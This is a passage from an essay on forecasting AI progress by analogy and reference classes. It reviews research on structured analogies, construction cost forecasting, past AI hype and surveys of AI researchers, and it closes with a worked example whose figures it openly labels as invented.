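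The new labels would make it easier to see what a forecaster did, though they can't settle which reference class is right. "The outside view says AGI is far away" sounds like a finding. If the forecaster wrote "AGI reminds me of fusion" instead, readers would be more likely to ask how the two are alike.

#### Where each side is right

Neither side has a convincing record on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away, and he based his views partly on an outside view of the AI boom. AGI has not arrived, but a century looks far too long now that AI systems prove famous theorems and carry out some AI research. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a future in which programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly toward human ability before it can improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count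 somewhat against him. AI progress since then has looked more like that scenario than the sudden self-improvement he expected.

Yudkowsky seems right that no class of past events is similar enough to AGI to give a trustworthy date, and that calling a method the outside view makes it sound more reliable than it has been shown to be. Hanson also seems right that people should test their concepts where evidence exists. Both can be right because a forecast of AGI has several parts, and only some of them lack precedents. Companies have built thousands of factories and power plants, so records of construction delays are a good guide to when new data centers will open. But no one has records of a field whose product does nearly all of its research. Forecasting that part requires a causal model, and even then forecasters currently use history to estimate the returns to AI research, drawing on past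 progress in areas such as image recognition and computer chess.

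## How well forecasting by analogy has worked, and how to do it better

Hanson advises testing ideas on familiar matters, and researchers have tested forecasting by analogy in this way. They tried it on pay disputes, consumer electronics, films and railways, where they could check the forecasts against what happened. The method often helped, though sometimes only a little, and most of these tasks are easier than forecasting a research field.

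### Predicting how disputes end

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid by a phone company, and a standoff between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, the experts read a description of up to two pages and chose from three to six possible outcomes.

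Some experts simply picked an outcome. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast. For the phone company, one expert rated a bank takeover at 8, a merger of government agencies at 4 and a merger of two facilities at 3. The expert had matched the bank takeover to a sale at about the original offer price, so that became the forecast.

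| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave only one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The 2007 journal version reports the same main results. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but the gain varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent for the dam and only from 0 to 8 percent for the takeover. Experts who could think of two analogies may also have known more about the subject, so pressing other people for a second analogy might not improve their forecasts. The researchers also did not assign experts to methods at random.

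The fixed rule seems to have been useful. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted the analogies they had listed. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Long experience in managing conflicts did not improve accuracy.

Later studies used a looser version of the method, in which people list and rate analogies but make the final forecast themselves. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts how many people would take up two government schemes, one of which subsidized laptops for students. Analogies improved accuracy by only 8.4 percent. A single group of five experts who discussed their analogies over dinner improved it by 54 percent.

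The closest of these tasks to forecasting research comes from *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, by Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami. Business students had to predict what share of its scientific objectives a disguised space mission would achieve, choosing from five ranges. Without help, 23 percent were right, compared with 27 percent when they used analogies. These percentages imply 12 correct answers from 53 students without help and 12 from 44 with analogies, so the evidence of a benefit is very weak. After group discussion, 57 percent of the groups were right, but there were only about eight groups, they had internet access, and most of the students had seen the question before.

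A research field lacks the fixed plan and list of objectives that even the space mission had, and it may take decades to find out whether a forecast was right.

### New products, films and investments

Companies often look to older products when forecasting sales of products they have not yet launched. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this approach on 21 products launched in the United States after 1995, including smartphones and digital cameras. They used 23 older products, such as fax machines and videocassette recorders, as analogies.

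They assumed that sales follow the Bass model, in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others copy them:

new buyers per year = (p + q · Y/m) × (m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have already bought the product, and m is the number who eventually will. The parameter p measures how readily people buy unprompted, and q measures how strongly they imitate others. The researchers took p and q from the older products. They used a value for m fitted to the new product's own sales, which a real forecaster would not have.

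| Older products used | Average error, as a share of average yearly sales |
|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar one | 65% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |
| The best one, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

Forecasting from the most similar product was not significantly better than forecasting from one chosen at random. The researchers had rated similarity on 13 attributes, including portability and price, and they suspect that irrelevant attributes canceled out the useful ones. Averaging several products helped, but using more than five or six added little.

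Part of the error arose because products launched after 1995 had a higher q, perhaps because the internet spread word of mouth or because prices fell faster. Data on the older products could not have shown this change. The process behind AI progress could change too, and AI forecasters don't have 23 similar cases and a standard curve to work from.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, report better results. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew. In a second study, film revenue forecasts that combined a reference class with judgments of how similar each film was to the one being forecast beat regression models.

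McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise of this kind at a private-equity company. A team expected a return of about 50 percent on an investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. McKinsey presents the comparison as the more accurate forecast but doesn't give the investment's actual return. The head of a film studio told McKinsey that he usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and had never used more than two. Studios could use more, since they have hundreds of finished films. AI forecasters have far fewer cases to compare with, and those cases resemble AI much less than thrillers resemble each other.

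### The cost of large projects

Reference classes have influenced practice most in construction budgeting. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, describes how they were first used in practice to forecast the costs of British transport projects, including the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. A planner collects past projects of the same type and checks how far each went over its estimate. If 80 of 100 overran by less than 50 percent, adding 50 percent to a new estimate should give about an 80 percent chance of staying within budget.

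Britain made the method mandatory for major public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun then fell from 38 to 5 percent. British projects finished within budget more often than the government had aimed for, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, did not meet that standard. Part of this improvement comes from setting larger budgets. The method makes estimates more realistic on average, but it can't identify which projects will go wrong. The Edinburgh tram and Crossrail both later went well over budget.

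*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and describes mostly favorable comparisons with other methods. A study of Turkish buildings found that reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts early in a project, while regression did better once the design was complete. An Icelandic study found no clear reason to switch to reference classes, possibly because the existing forecasts were already accurate.

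The method works on construction costs because the estimates are usually wrong in the same direction, which forecasters can correct for. Past AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so they don't support a similar correction.

### Were earlier AI booms a good reason for doubt?

People have often argued that new forecasts of rapid AI progress are probably wrong because AI researchers promised too much before. This argument uses AI's past booms as a reference class. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that record for Open Philanthropy by reading several histories of the field and tracking down the original forecasts.

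Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

Some of this optimism came from an analogy between tasks. Early researchers believed that great chess relied on the same principles as all intelligent behavior, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to general intelligence. The program that beat Kasparov was not close to general intelligence. Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research has a similar form, but today's systems are much less specialized, and the ones that prove theorems also write software.

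There is less evidence of past hype about human-level AI than its reputation suggests. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent expected adult-level AI to take more than fifty years. The 1980s boom was mainly about expert systems for narrow commercial uses. So there was roughly one period in which leading researchers were badly overoptimistic about human-level AI, which is a very small reference class.

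There were better reasons for doubt at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1963 that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at best, while the brain was then thought to have about ten billion. He thought this line of research had a long-range future but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. Muehlhauser finds the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the period's methods largely correct. He thinks an analyst who had spent more than forty hours on the question would probably have sided with the skeptics, though he admits that he reads their arguments with hindsight.

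Shannon's argument was more useful than a general distrust of hype because forecasters could tell from it what would have to change. By 2016 that had changed, and researchers were training networks with many millions of adjustable parameters on fast chips, but the history of failed promises was the same. Ten years later, AI systems prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and write most of the code at leading AI companies. Earlier booms were a good reason to ask optimists for evidence, but a forecaster who relied on them in 2016 to predict another slow decade would have been badly wrong.

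### How surveys of AI researchers have done

Surveys show how well experts forecast without formally using analogies. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared two surveys with events up to 2023. In one, from 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. By Alexander's count, their median forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and the forecast for the essay, 2023, was exactly right.

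In 2022 about 740 researchers, most of them new, answered the same questions. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. Some had been reached before the survey, including one that the survey's judges thought a poker program had reached in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

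Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a problem of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. In the six years between the two surveys, the median forecast moved three years further into the future. Changing the question's wording made a larger difference. In 2016, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question asked about automating every occupation.

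Later events have revealed more errors, with some forecasts too late and others too early. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037, but AI systems were doing it by 2026. The 2016 group also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in late 2026 Erdil expected them to fold it at ordinary human speed only by the end of 2027.

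Any method based on analogies should at least do better than these surveys. Nobody knows whether comparisons with other research fields would, because none of this work measured how often they forecast AI progress correctly. The surveys did not record how respondents reached their answers, and the experiments on analogies were about disputes, products and projects.

### A worked example

The experiments still suggest that forecasters can make such a forecast more carefully by using several cases, rating them on causes, and applying a fixed rule to turn them into a number. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether growth in METR's task-length measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, will slow within three years.

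The forecaster starts by defining the outcome. "Slow" could mean that the task length METR measures takes more than 14 months to double, on average, between December 2026 and December 2029. Task length would then grow less than about sixfold over those three years, compared with about 35-fold at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The definition also needs a rule for settling the forecast if METR can no longer measure such long tasks, which is a real possibility.

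The forecaster should next list the fields to compare, before looking up how they turned out. One possible rule is to include every technology whose main performance measure improved exponentially for six years while spending on it rose quickly. Old lists of funded programs can help find technologies that people later abandoned. The rule should also set the date at which the forecaster asks the question about each field, such as the end of its sixth year of fast progress. Otherwise, someone who knows when a field stalled could choose a date just before the stall or long before it.

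Collecting past cases for comparison can be quick. McKinsey Quarterly reports that in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, took little more than 36 hours to compile a list of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns to compare with the Iraq war.

Several people then rate each field's similarity to AI without seeing its outcome, which someone else looks up. Green and Armstrong recommend at least five experts, and their results support choosing people with direct experience of the cases. The raters should consider only features that plausibly affect the outcome. Here they give each field 0 to 3 points for each of three causes: how fast spending on the main input was growing, how quickly researchers could test ideas, and how much the technology helped with its own development.

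All the figures in this table are invented, and letters stand for the fields so that no one mistakes them for real histories.

| Field | Spending growth | Speed of testing | Help with own development | Similarity | Slowed within three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | No |
| D (abandoned) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| E | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | No |
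| F (abandoned) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |

To combine the cases, the forecaster divides the similarity points of the fields that slowed by the points of all the fields:

(6 + 4 + 3) ÷ 36 = 36 percent

Green and Armstrong predicted outcomes more accurately by using each expert's closest analogy than by pooling all the analogies, which gave the right answer only 39 to 40 percent of the time. But they were choosing among outcomes. Estimating a probability takes more than one case, because a single case can only give 0 or 100 percent. Field A alone, for example, would have implied that a slowdown was impossible.

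The forecaster can now vary the list to see how much the answer depends on it:

| Change to the list | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Count all fields equally | 38% |
| Drop field A | 46% |
| Drop field B | 23% |
| Leave out the two abandoned fields | 21% |

Removing one of the eight fields can move the answer from 36 percent to as low as 23 percent or as high as 46 percent. The weights hardly matter in this example, so searching for missing fields would be more important than the raters' arguments about whether a field deserves a 2 or a 3.

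The last step is to adjust for current evidence about AI, using Bayes' rule. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Suppose the forecaster thinks this report would be half as likely if a slowdown were coming within three years as it would be otherwise. The odds of a slowdown then halve from 13:23 to 6.5:23, which is a probability of 22 percent. The same adjustment gives 30 percent for the list without field A and 13 percent for the list without field B.

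The adjustment depends on judgment as much as the list does. Another forecaster might put more weight on the shortage of chips for experiments and decide that the evidence as a whole is 1.5 times as likely if a slowdown is coming as if one isn't. That would raise the answer from 36 to 46 percent. Neither forecaster should count the same fact twice. For example, the ratings already account for AI's help with its own development, so the adjustment should cover only what has been learned about it since the raters gave their scores.

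A reasonable forecast to publish would be "about 20 percent, or 13 to 30 percent depending on one field," along with the list, the ratings and the adjustment. In December 2029 anyone could score it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for a slowdown and 0 for none. A forecast of 22 percent would score 0.05 if the measure did not slow and 0.61 if it did.

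One score would provide very little evidence about how well the method works. But forecasters could apply the same procedure to fifty questions about different AI measures, each with a deadline of a year or less, and make a second set of forecasts by extending each measure's own trend. If the analogies did not score better than the trend lines, there would be little reason to trust analogies for ten-year forecasts.
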